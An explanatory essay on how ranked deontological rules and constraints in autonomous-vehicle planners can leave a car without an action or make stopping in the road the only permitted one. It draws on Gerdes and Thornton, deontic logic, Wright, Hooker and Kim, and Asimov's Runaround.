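# Rule conflicts in autonomous vehicles governed by ranked duties, and the hazard of stopping in the road

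## How duties are written into a driving controller

In an autonomous vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, so designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle must never do and what it may give up when it cannot have everything. One way is to write duties into the software as deontological rules, which require or forbid a kind of action regardless of its overall consequences. Examples are "do not hit a pedestrian" and "do not cross a double yellow line". If designers also rank the rules, so that the vehicle breaks the lower-ranked one when it cannot obey both, they have a rule hierarchy.

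Such hierarchies run into difficulty even in ordinary traffic. In some situations, no action available to the vehicle satisfies the rules. In others, the only one that does is stopping in the road. Neither case shows that stopping is safe, which needs separate evidence.

### The driving software, and a van in the way

Engineers usually divide the driving software into four parts. Perception turns camera, radar and laser scanner readings into a list of objects with positions and types. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, and control turns the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of ways to build traffic law into automated driving, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain that planning often has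 two layers. A behaviour planner selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a motion planner computes the exact path. Rules can enter at either layer. In one system that the survey covers, the behaviour planner can no longer change lanes to overtake as soon as the car detects a no-passing zone. In the motion planner, a rule about following distance becomes an inequality, d ≥ d_min, which the computed path has to satisfy.

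In an invented but ordinary example, a car 1.9 m wide travels at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h) in the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide. Ahead of it, a stopped van blocks the rightmost 2.0 m of the lane. This leaves 1.5 m free, so the car cannot pass within its lane. To pass with 0.5 m of clearance, the car needs its right side 2.5 m from the lane's right edge. Its left side is then 4.4 m from that edge, so the car extends 0.9 m over the centre line into the oncoming lane.

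### Costs

A motion planner has a great many possible paths to choose from. The usual method is to give each path a number, its cost, and take the path with the lowest. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, build an account of machine ethics on this method. The two Stanford engineers begin with a cost that has no ethics in it at all, for a car that should follow a desired path without jerking the wheel:

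J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

J is the total cost of a path. The planner predicts the error e(i) at each of N future moments, where the error is the gap between where the car would be and where it should be. The first sum adds the squares of these errors, so doubling an error quadruples its contribution to J. The second sum, from j = 1 to N − 1, adds up how much the steering angle δ changes from each moment to the next. The designer picks the weights C₁ and C₂. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

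In the van example, the desired path is the centre of the lane, 1.75 m from the right edge. To pass, the centre of the car has to be 3.45 m from that edge, an error of 1.7 m. If ten of the N moments fall while the car is alongside the van, each contributes 1.7² = 2.89, so together they add 28.9 × C₁ to J, and steering out and back increases J further. If the car instead drives straight on into the back of the van, its error is zero throughout and the wheel never turns, so J = 0, the lowest value the formula can give.

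The designer therefore has to account for the van, and one option is to add another cost for risk or damage. Gerdes and Thornton point out that this amounts to consequentialism, the family of ethical views on which the right act is the one with the best results. If a cost function captured everything that matters morally, the path that minimised it would be the right path. Since the controller can redo the calculation for every new situation, they compare this approach to act consequentialism, which judges each act separately by its results.

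Gerdes and Thornton do not think a single cost function is enough, partly because someone must decide whose harm counts. A car that minimises harm to society as a whole will sometimes injure its own occupants to spare others, and few people would buy it. A car that puts heavy weight on its occupants may put little on pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the occupants less than hitting another car does. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, adds a more troubling case, in which a car that minimises expected injury hits the motorcyclist with a helmet instead of the one without. Gerdes and Thornton also doubt that detailed calculations of who would be hurt, and how badly, are worth much, because a laser scanner gives a far poorer picture of a street than a human driver has, and object recognition makes mistakes.

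Their scheme still makes considerable use of costs. They suggest, for instance, that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an automated ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians.

### Constraints

A designer can rule out collisions instead of penalising them in J. The planner then minimises J only over paths that meet certain conditions. A condition that the planner may never break, however much keeping it raises J, is called a hard constraint.

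In the van example, let y be the distance from the lane's right edge to the centre of the car. Staying in the lane means 0.95 ≤ y ≤ 2.55. Keeping half a metre from the van means y ≥ 3.45 for as long as the car is beside it. The path into the back of the van, which cost nothing a moment ago, now drops out before any comparison of costs begins. So does every path past the van, since no value of y meets both conditions. (In Gerdes and Thornton's own simulation of a blocked lane, a car with hard lane boundaries came to a halt and had no means of continuing.)

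Gerdes and Thornton associate deontological ethics with constraints. Goodall had earlier described deontological ethics for machines as a set of limits or rules that the machine cannot violate, and a hard constraint is such a limit.

A planner will hardly ever accept a collision if it is penalized a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton object to this approach on two grounds. First, when one penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the problem can become poorly conditioned, which means that small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the answer, and the car may receive rapidly changing or extreme commands. They see the same difficulty in Pascal's wager, where one vast penalty outweighs every other consideration. Second, a weighted sum hides what the designer means. It trades everything in it against everything else at some rate, yet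 nobody believes that enough smooth steering would make up for hitting a pedestrian. A constraint puts the pedestrian first without setting any such rate.

This seems right, but the guarantee has conditions. A car under a no-collision constraint avoids every collision that some available set of commands would avoid, and Gerdes and Thornton claim no more than that. Even this depends on the car having detected the pedestrian and correctly predicted the pedestrian's next step. Writing duties as constraints also has a side effect that matters a good deal for the van. The optimisation treats physical limits, such as maximum braking, and limits chosen by a designer, such as a double yellow line, as equally unbreakable.

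### Three ranked rules and a doubtful fourth

For an order of duties, Gerdes and Thornton turn to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, then require it to obey human orders, then require it to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones above it. Gerdes and Thornton keep the form and change the content:

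1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or a cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or rule 2.

The word "collide" deliberately replaces Asimov's "harm". A robot that must prevent harm needs some idea of what harm is and which actions lead to it, whereas one that must prevent collisions needs to know what sort of object is in front of it. Gerdes and Thornton thought in 2016 that perception systems could already do this, with some errors. The narrower duty also means that nobody has to program a car to deliberately enter an accident it could have avoided.

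Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the ranking can give a worse total result. A slight injury to a pedestrian might harm society less than extensive property damage, but the rules forbid causing the injury to prevent the damage. They guess that people would accept such results in rare cases in return for cars that clearly put human life first, but they offer no survey to support this. They also concede that a car could keep all three rules and still leave other vehicles with no way to avoid a crash. They would enforce the ranking through soft constraints, which the planner may break at a stated penalty.

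Gerdes and Thornton write a fourth rule requiring the vehicle to obey traffic law except where that conflicts with the first three, but they question whether it belongs on the list. They observe that human drivers treat much of traffic law as guidance. Drivers roll through four-way stops, and Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at these junctions because they waited for other cars to stop completely. Highway traffic commonly exceeds the posted limit. In cities, drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle, which is nearly the same situation as the van example. In all these cases, drivers seem to weigh the law against other goals rather than treat it as absolute.

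What people do is weak evidence of what a machine ought to do, and Gerdes and Thornton themselves find it unsettling to program a robot to bend the law systematically. Their case rests more on other road users, whose expectations about traffic flow and travel time are already based on some flexibility in the rules. They tentatively propose treating collision avoidance as a matter of constraints and the rules of the road as a matter of costs. Goodall raises a similar doubt with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch blocks the lane and there is no oncoming traffic. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line, but a car that must follow the law would wait for someone to clear the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but engineers would then need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" precise enough for a computer to apply when its identification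 of objects is always somewhat uncertain.

### What the cars on the road use

It is hard to tell how closely any of this describes the driverless taxis now in service, because they mix written rules and cost functions with components that learned their behaviour from data. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer that checks them in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based and monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. Some rivals rely on a single "end-to-end" model that turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, called that approach risky in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in the contrast.

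Companies have published little about which conditions are hard, how they rank, or what happens when a checker rejects every proposal. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, credited Waymo's 2025 account with revealing only "a little more" than before. A duty such as "keep out of the oncoming lane" might therefore be in a check, in a cost function, or only in behavior that a model learned from its training examples, and someone watching the car could not tell which.

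### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Engineers and regulators have a separate vocabulary for a trip that cannot go on. A driving system has an operational design domain: the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which its designers meant it to work. Fallback is what the vehicle does when its normal planner cannot or should not continue. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standards body names two triggers for it, a failure that affects the driving and an exit from the operational design domain. A human may take over in some systems. A driverless one has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. (SAE issued a revised edition in September 2026.)

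European law has nearly the same definition, and it covers the manoeuvre as well as the final state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risks in traffic by "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) is stricter and excludes any stop that takes no account of the surroundings, even if it happens to end safely.

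It is less clear where the vehicle must stop. SAE's 2021 text allows a stop in the current travel path as well as a longer manoeuvre out of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a similar range in proposed guidance for the United Nations rules on automated driving, from stopping in lane to finding the nearest parking spot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that if the term covers whatever stop a system can manage, no system can fail to meet it. It proposed separating the attainable condition from the expected one. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be both, since no driving system could have done better. When a collision with a deer destroys the sensors of a car that could otherwise have reached the shoulder, a stop in the lane is only the attainable condition, and the system has failed to reach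 the expected one, a stop on the shoulder.

If the car behind the van stops because it is not allowed to cross the centre line, the stop comes from its ordinary planner. Its sensors work and the street is inside its operational design domain, so neither trigger for fallback in SAE's 2021 definitions has occurred. The car is therefore not in a minimal risk condition, even though it is standing still in a live lane, as a car in that condition might be.

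## How a hierarchy of rules can fail to name an action

The purpose of a rule hierarchy is to settle conflicts, so it is puzzling that one could ever leave the vehicle without an answer. But a ranking only determines which of two rules gives way, and several other things have to be in place before an action follows from it. There are five ways for this to go wrong:

- Infeasibility: every rule is a hard constraint and no path satisfies them all. A van appears so close that the car can neither stop in time nor get past within its lane.
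- Self-conflict: a single rule makes two demands that the car cannot both meet. Two pedestrians step into the road, and the car will hit one or the other.
- A missing ranking or a tie: nobody has ranked the two rules, or the options break them equally badly. A stop sign stands in a place where the law forbids stopping.
- A gap: no rule applies. A car with rules for red, amber and green lights reaches a signal that has lost power.
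- Reversal: the preferred action keeps changing as the vehicle moves. A car heads for the left side of an obstacle, then the right, then the left again.

### The van at ten metres

Suppose the van from the earlier example comes into view only 10 m ahead, because a truck that was hiding it has changed lanes. The car is travelling at 13 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. At 8 m/s² this is 169/16, or 10.6 m, even if the brakes act instantly. After 10 m the car is still moving at √(13² − 2 × 8 × 10) = 3 m/s, and it hits the van. Steering avoids the van, but the car is 0.4 m too wide for the free part of the lane, so it has to cross the centre line. No mixture of steering and braking avoids both hitting the van and crossing the line.

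If "do not collide" and "do not cross the centre line" are both hard constraints, no permitted path is left, and engineers call the planning problem infeasible. The planner then returns no path, not even the least bad one, because it has no measure of how bad a forbidden path is. A separate fallback has to take over. A simple fallback would brake fully in the lane, so the car would hit the van at 3 m/s even if the oncoming lane were empty.

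The designers may well have ranked the collision rule above the rule about the line. The ranking makes no difference here, because the planner treats all hard constraints as equally unbreakable. Gerdes and Thornton describe dilemmas in exactly these terms, as mathematically infeasible problems, and they point out that each added constraint makes one more likely. They also insist that the car must do something more than establish that no ideal action exists. Under their soft constraints, each rule holds until the problem becomes infeasible, and the solver then replaces it with a very high cost, higher for a more important rule. The car would then cross the line, provided the oncoming lane was clear. (Once every breach has a size and every rule a place in a complete order, some available option is always at least as good as the rest.)

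Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to...*, objects more broadly that hardwired ethical rules leave a machine with no course of action when every option causes some harm. This is true of hard constraints that have no fallback, but not of all hardwired rules, because the designer also fixes Gerdes and Thornton's penalties in advance, and those do produce an action.

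Checking the rules for contradictions beforehand would not have helped either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes the philosopher Ruth Marcus's definition, by which a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The two rules in the van example meet this definition, because a car on an empty road obeys both. The entry notes that such consistency is no comfort to someone whose rules conflict in the actual world.

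### One rule against itself

Philosophers use "dilemma" more narrowly than Gerdes and Thornton do. In the encyclopedia's account, a person in a moral dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon doesn't meet the last condition. People should normally return what they borrow, but not a weapon to a friend who has gone out of their mind, because preventing harm matters more. The van example doesn't meet it either, if avoiding a collision matters more than staying behind a painted line. The right action is then obvious, but the planner has no means of identifying it.

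The case of the two pedestrians is harder. The car can miss the one on the left or the one on the right, but not both, and the rule "do not collide with a pedestrian" protects each of them. Ranking this rule above every other does not help, because a rule cannot override itself. The encyclopedia's example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

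Some philosophers reply that the real duty in such a case is to save one or the other. The encyclopedia calls this natural in less terrible cases. If a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say the rescuer does wrong no matter which one they save. For the car, the duty becomes "hit no more pedestrians than you must", which it can fulfil. This duty doesn't determine which pedestrian the car should miss. A violation score may settle that, for instance if the car would strike one of them at 3 m/s and the other at 10 m/s. If the scores are equal, the conflict remains unsettled unless the planner has an arbitrary tie-breaker.

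### Can duties really conflict?

Philosophers have long disputed whether true moral dilemmas exist, and two short proofs have shaped the debate. Here O(A) means "the car ought to do A", A is avoiding the left-hand pedestrian, and B is avoiding the right-hand one. In a dilemma, O(A) and O(B) are both true, but the car cannot do both A and B.

The first proof assumes that if an act is obligatory, whatever it makes inevitable is obligatory too. If the car misses the right-hand pedestrian, it inevitably hits the left-hand one, so O(B) implies O(not A). The car then ought to do A and ought not to do A. This contradicts a second assumption, that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

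The other proof starts from "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do what is beyond their power. It adds the agglomeration principle, that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. If the car ought to miss one pedestrian and ought to miss the other, then it ought to miss both, and therefore it can, which is false.

Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject an assumption from each proof. In the first, they usually reject the assumption that whatever an obligatory act makes inevitable is also obligatory. In the second, some reject "ought implies can" and others, including Bernard Williams, reject agglomeration. Opponents keep the assumptions and deny that dilemmas exist. They add that not knowing which duty prevails does not prove that neither does. According to the encyclopedia, most of the debate has concerned the second proof, although the assumptions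 of the first are harder to give up.

A set of hard constraints builds in agglomeration, the principle that separate duties combine into a duty to fulfil them all, because the planner searches for one path that satisfies every constraint. If "ought implies can" is true, constraints that no path can satisfy together misdescribe the car's duties. But the principle does not determine which constraint to drop, so the designer needs another basis for choosing, whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right.

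### Duties that nobody has ranked

Ranking duties at all may also be a mistake. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that it is not credible for one moral principle always to prevail over another. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be mild and the promise very important. He proposed prima facie duties instead, each of which holds unless another duty outweighs it in the particular case. Similarly, leaving a cyclist plenty of room seems more important than staying out of the oncoming lane, yet few people would want a car to move half a metre towards an approaching truck to give the cyclist five more centimetres.

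*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* reports a further argument from Thomas Nagel, that values come from different sources which cannot always be compared, so some conflicts may have no resolution. Options that cannot be compared are different from options that are tied. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, a slight improvement to one makes it the better route, whereas a slight improvement to one of two options that nothing ranks may leave them just as hard to compare. A coin toss is therefore a good way to settle a tie, but a doubtful way to choose when the designers have not decided which rule matters more.

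Ross left the weighing to the judgement of thoughtful and well-educated people. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, examine an attempt by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson to have a machine do this weighing. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses a medicine that would bring a small benefit, and the machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. It scores each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2). The machine then learns a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on such cases.

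The Andersons would not let the machine choose when ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that "not making a choice is itself a choice". The objection is particularly strong for a car, which can travel 13 m during each second of indecision. Even an instruction to do nothing has to specify whether the car keeps its speed or brakes.

### A logic for conflicting obligations

The stop sign example in the list of failures comes from *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*. One traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Nobody intended the conflict, and each law is reasonable by itself.

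Engineers who want to prove things about a controller need a logic that can describe this situation. The logics they normally use deal with what must happen and what can happen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why these are a poor fit for duties. If something is necessarily true, then it is true, but cars do not always do what they ought to do. If "the car ought to stay in its lane" meant "the car necessarily stays in its lane", a car that had left its lane would create a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so engineers could not use the logic to work out what such a car should do next.

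Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, avoids this problem, but its standard version has another. It includes the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and it follows that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. An engineer therefore cannot write down the case of the stop sign without contradicting the logic itself. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, shows that simply deleting the axiom makes things worse. Let p be stopping at the sign:

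1. The car ought to do p.
2. The car ought to do not-p.
3. By agglomeration, the car ought to do both p and not-p.
4. Anything follows from "p and not-p", and the logic makes whatever follows from an obligation obligatory too. So the car ought to do q, where q is any action whatever.

The car now has a duty to accelerate, a duty to reverse and a duty to sound its horn for an hour. A controller can no more choose an action from this list than from an empty one.

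Logicians have weakened various steps to stop the explosion. Wright finds that some of the resulting logics are too weak to support ordinary arguments. For example, most of the logics that tolerate contradictions cannot derive "Smith ought to do alternative service" from "Smith ought to fight or do alternative service" and "Smith ought not to fight". Wright mainly objects that these logics tolerate a conflict when they should force somebody to resolve it.

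Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead derive duties from the value of outcomes. In their logic, an action is optimal unless another available action is better whatever other road users do. When the car has finitely many choices, at least one is always optimal, and several may be. This guarantees that the car has an action to take, but only because someone has already put a value on every outcome. The designer has to choose those values, which brings back the difficulty Ross and Nagel raised.

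### Wright's appeal to public authority

Wright's own approach is Kantian, and it concerns law more than ethics. Kant defined a right action as one that can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Wright takes this to mean that legal duties ought to be consistent with one another. When legislators create conflicts by accident, justice requires a legislature, a court or an executive body to revise the law. Wright compares the duties in a true dilemma, before any such revision, to zero divided by zero, for which any answer fits as well as any other.

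In Wright's driving example, five people are crossing an interstate highway illegally, and a self-driving car can avoid killing them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. Under strict liability, where the manufacturer pays regardless of fault, the manufacturer will program the car to swerve, since one death costs less than five. Where a victim's own fault bars compensation, the manufacturer will program it to continue. Wright accepts both results because each comes from a legitimate body of law. This follows from his theory, but many readers will see it as a reason to doubt the theory, since who dies depends on how much the manufacturer would have to pay.

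Wright implements the approach in non-monotonic logic, which, unlike ordinary logic, lets a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion. In the tool Wright uses, answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and facts, and a solver lists every consistent set of conclusions they support, each called an answer set. Wright begins with strict rules that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. Once a penguin is added, the program has no answer set, so it no longer yields even the conclusion that an ordinary bird flies. The infeasible planner failed in the same way, producing no command to brake even though no rule forbade braking.

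Wright therefore gives rules exceptions that the solver may switch on. Applied to the stop sign, this method yields three answer sets:

- The car ought to stop, and the rule about military bases has an exception.
- The car ought not to stop, and the rule about stop signs has an exception.
- Both rules have exceptions, and there is no ruling at all.

Wright adds a line of code that removes any answer set without a ruling. Two answer sets remain, and a public authority must choose between them and write the exception into the law. Wright deliberately does not let the program favour the more specific law, because lawyers disagree about when specific laws should prevail.

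This is a good way to find conflicts before a car meets them, and an authority can settle a conflict like the stop sign in front of a base once for everyone. It is less useful to a car that has already arrived at the sign. Wright says that a machine should degrade gracefully when the law is unresolved, and that a separate ethical system might play a role there, but leaves that system to others. It is also unclear whether the car may choose. *Rightful Machines* says that an agent that chooses without an explicit grant of discretion acts lawlessly, but *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, which shares much of the thesis's argument and wording, says that, as far as the law is concerned, one may resolve such a conflict however one wishes.

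### Testing one plan at a time

Hooker and Kim do not use a ranking. They test each possible action separately by asking whether the reasons for it are consistent. They apply this test to action plans, which have the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The programmer is responsible for the plan, since the machine only carries it out.

Their generalization principle requires that the reasons for a plan would still hold if everyone acted on it. An ambulance driver who plans to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails this test. If every ambulance driver did this, the authorities would crack down, and the driver could no longer expect to get away with it.

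A second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans. In Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, agent a's plan to do A₁ for reasons C₁ is consistent with another person's plan to do A₂ for reasons C₂ when

◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂)

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and □ₐ means "rationality requires a to believe that". So either a can rationally believe that both actions are possible together, or a need not believe that both sets of reasons could apply at once. The second option explains why it is acceptable to pull someone out of the path of a car, since that person planned to cross if no car was coming and the rescuer acts only because one is.

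Kim and colleagues apply the test to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking hard might cause a rear-end crash, but because it might not, the programmer can rationally believe that braking is consistent with the plans of the person behind. Failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is inconsistent with nearly anything the pedestrian planned to do. Only braking passes the test, so the car should brake.

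The verdict seems right, but it depends on one harm being certain and the other only possible. Hooker and Kim say that braking passes even if a safe outcome is improbable, so the test gives the same answer whether the chance of a rear-end crash is 5% or 95%. If the car is certain to hit one of two pedestrians whichever way it steers, both plans fail. Hooker and Kim's third principle requires the agent to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit, but only from those that pass the first two tests. In this hardest case, their method therefore leaves no permitted action, as happened with the infeasible planner.

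### A controller with two principles for four cases

Narayanan's controller is meant to avoid this outcome by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. It decides whether a car should take over from a human driver, using the distance to the vehicle ahead, the position in the lane and the speed. One component rates a takeover as right or wrong, meaning whether there is a duty to intervene. A second rates it as good or bad, with the driver's autonomy in mind. Both ratings run from 1 to 10. A final component combines them using two principles:

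- If taking control is right and good, take control.
- If taking control is wrong and bad, do not take control.

Both are hard to dispute, but they apply only when the two ratings agree. They leave out takeovers that are right but bad, or wrong but good, which are the cases where anyone would want an ethical controller.

Narayanan ran a simulation that produced 308 samples. In 227 of them the controller found no reason to take over, in 61 it found that it should, and 20 fell into a "grey state" in between. In all 20, both ratings were exactly 5.5, the midpoint of the scale. This looks like the software's default when it has no rule to use, and probably has little to do with finely balanced reasons. The principles inside each component apply only when all three sensors show low risk or all three show high risk, so neither applies to any degree if the car ahead is dangerously close but the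 lane position is perfect. If so, the grey state is a gap in the rules, and Narayanan assigns no action to it. The figure of 20 doesn't show how common the grey state is, because the simulation took fewer samples while its values were steady.

Both components use the same three sensors and apply their principles under the same conditions, so their ratings rose and fell together in all 308 samples, and mixed cases never came up. The outcome of a mixed case can still be calculated from the published settings. The good/bad rating switches from "bad" to "good" between 5 and 6, while the right/wrong rating changes gradually over the whole scale. A takeover that scores 4 for right and 7.4 for good comes out at about 6.0, on the threshold for taking control. One that scores 6.5 for right and 5 for good comes out at about 4.9, just inside the range for leaving the driver in charge. The good/bad rating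 prevails in both examples because of the shape of a curve that Narayanan chose for demonstration, not because of any stated principle.

Narayanan also built a version for dilemmas, in which a car can no longer stop for a child in the road and would probably kill an adult if it swerved onto the pavement. One of its principles is that evasive action is good if the pedestrian ahead is young. The simulation gave 26 outputs, and Narayanan counted those above the median as "brake and swerve" and those below as "brake and go straight ahead". The median splits any set of outputs roughly in half, regardless of the ethics, so it cannot show where swerving becomes justified. Narayanan's software then learned rules from these outputs, but none of them covers a pedestrian aged 27.

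### The robot that ran in circles

The best-known story about conflicting robot rules is Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), where the Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in full. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. When it does not come back, they find it running in a huge circle around the pool. The Second Law, obedience, draws it towards the selenium, while the Third Law, self-preservation, drives it away from a danger there. The engineers gave the order casually, which weakened the pull of the Second Law, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because the robot was so expensive. According to the study guide LitCharts, Speedy circles where the two laws "motivate him to exactly the same degree".

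This could not happen under the laws as Asimov words them, because the Second Law ranks above the Third. A robot that followed the ranking strictly would walk straight to the pool and perhaps be destroyed. Speedy's laws instead work as forces of varying strength. Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 200/d at a distance of d metres. The two balance at 100 m, and doubling the push only moves the balance point to 200 m. In the story, the engineers try to drive Speedy home by putting a dangerous acid in its path, but it settles into a new route. They free it only when one of them walks into mortal danger, which brings in the First Law.

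*Runaround* is therefore more a warning about weighted costs than about hierarchies. A car whose cost function weighs progress against distance from traffic could creep out of a side street and stop where the two balance, with its front end in the path of other cars.

Strict rankings can also produce reversals when two options are nearly equal. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle with a pedestrian on each side, its top rule is to stay as far from pedestrians as possible, and it replans ten times a second. The sensors measure a gap of 1.51 m on the left and 1.50 m on the right, so the car steers left. A tenth of a second later the readings are swapped, and it steers right. A lower-ranked rule favouring smooth steering cannot prevent this, because a strict, or lexicographic, ranking uses lower rules only to break ties, so one centimetre on the top rule outweighs any amount of swerving.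 From 20 m away at 13 m/s, the car has time for about fifteen such decisions before it reaches the obstacle. A designer can make the planner keep to its chosen side unless the other is better by, say, 20 cm. This stops the weaving but gives up the strict ranking, because the car now accepts a slightly worse result on its top rule to keep a steady course.

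## How strict rules can make stopping the only permitted action

In the failures described so far, the rules left the planner with no action, or with none it could settle on. A vehicle can also stop in the road when its rules are consistent and its planner works as specified, if the only paths the rules permit end in a stop.

### The van at forty metres

Suppose the car from the earlier example is again travelling at 13 m/s, but the van comes into view 40 m ahead instead of 10 m. Braking at 4 m/s² stops the car in 13²/(2 × 4) = 21.1 m, with 18.9 m to spare, and it can stay in the centre of its lane. The car therefore satisfies both hard constraints, "do not collide" and "do not cross the centre line". The planning problem is feasible, so no fallback takes over.

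Seeing the van earlier does not make it easier to pass, because the free part of the lane is still only 1.5 m wide. Every permitted path ends behind the van, and the paths differ only in how hard the car brakes and where it stops. The planner computes a new path several times a second, but each one keeps the car behind the van until the van moves. That may take two minutes if the driver is delivering a parcel, but if the van has broken down, the rules set no limit on how long the car waits.

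### What a stationary car obeys

Most driving rules are prohibitions, and a stationary car breaks very few of them. It does not speed, run a red light or drift out of its lane. It also keeps Gerdes and Thornton's three collision rules, because it cannot run into other vehicles, even though they may run into it. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) identifies three basic responsibilities in the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American states' traffic laws. Drivers must stay in their lane as nearly as practicable, keep a reasonable distance from the vehicle ahead, and drive no faster than is reasonable. A car standing behind the van meets all three. The code generally forbids stopping in an intersection or a crosswalk, but makes an exception for stops that are "necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic".

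A positive duty, such as "get past the van", requires something to happen. Human drivers hardly need such a duty, because they already want to get somewhere. A planner has only the goals its designers give it, and designers who turn a traffic code into constraints can easily include the prohibitions but omit the goal of reaching a destination, which the code leaves unstated.

Some designers leave out positive duties on purpose. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) formalises only traffic rules that set limits a driver must never violate. Other researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, which has operators for "until" and "eventually". The paper omits these operators on the grounds that the simpler rules closely match a vehicle's safety obligations. That is reasonable for proving that cars will not collide. But without "eventually", no rule can require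 the car to get past the van at some point, so under the rules alone an endless wait is no different from a short one.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) finds a similar gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye that should prevent all collisions if everyone follows them. One rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Four cars that reach a junction together can all obey it by waiting for one another. The paper suggests adding a requirement that some car receive the right of way, since traffic otherwise comes to a standstill.

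### A blocked lane in simulation

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a situation much like the van example. A car drives along a straight two-lane road with a shoulder on the right, and an obstacle blocks its lane. The car can stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder.

When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, or crossing them carried a very high penalty, the car stopped in front of the obstacle. Gerdes and Thornton grant that this might be safest for that one car. But the car could not continue, and it and the obstacle together blocked more of the road for the traffic behind. If the obstacle is a van 6 m long and a car 4.5 m long stops 3 m behind it, the blocked stretch grows from 6 m to 13.5 m. The next driver has to spend longer in the oncoming lane to get past, and a second car with the same rules would stop too and lengthen the blockage.

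With soft boundaries, the result depended on the penalty for crossing each one. When the penalty for the left boundary was low, as designers can set it in a passing zone, the simulated car passed on the left. Avoiding other vehicles remained a hard constraint, so the car could pass only when nothing was coming. Where the road does not allow passing, perhaps because a car cannot detect oncoming traffic in time, lowering that penalty may be wrong, however long the delay. In another simulation, the car used the shoulder instead. Designers could allow this at speed, to keep traffic flowing, or only after the car has stopped and has no other way to move.

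The simulations show that designers can produce each behaviour by choosing the penalties, but softening the boundary is not enough to make the car pass the van. The basic cost function J is zero when the car stops in the centre of the lane and positive when it passes the van, even if there is no penalty for crossing the line. The car will pass only if delay is also penalised.

Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of traffic law. D'Amato, Gerdes and colleagues rank three duties: maintain the duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. They include no separate duty to make progress, and say the legal system already reflects the balance between safety and mobility that society demands. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Gerdes says that an autonomous vehicle should break the law only when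 necessary to avoid a collision.

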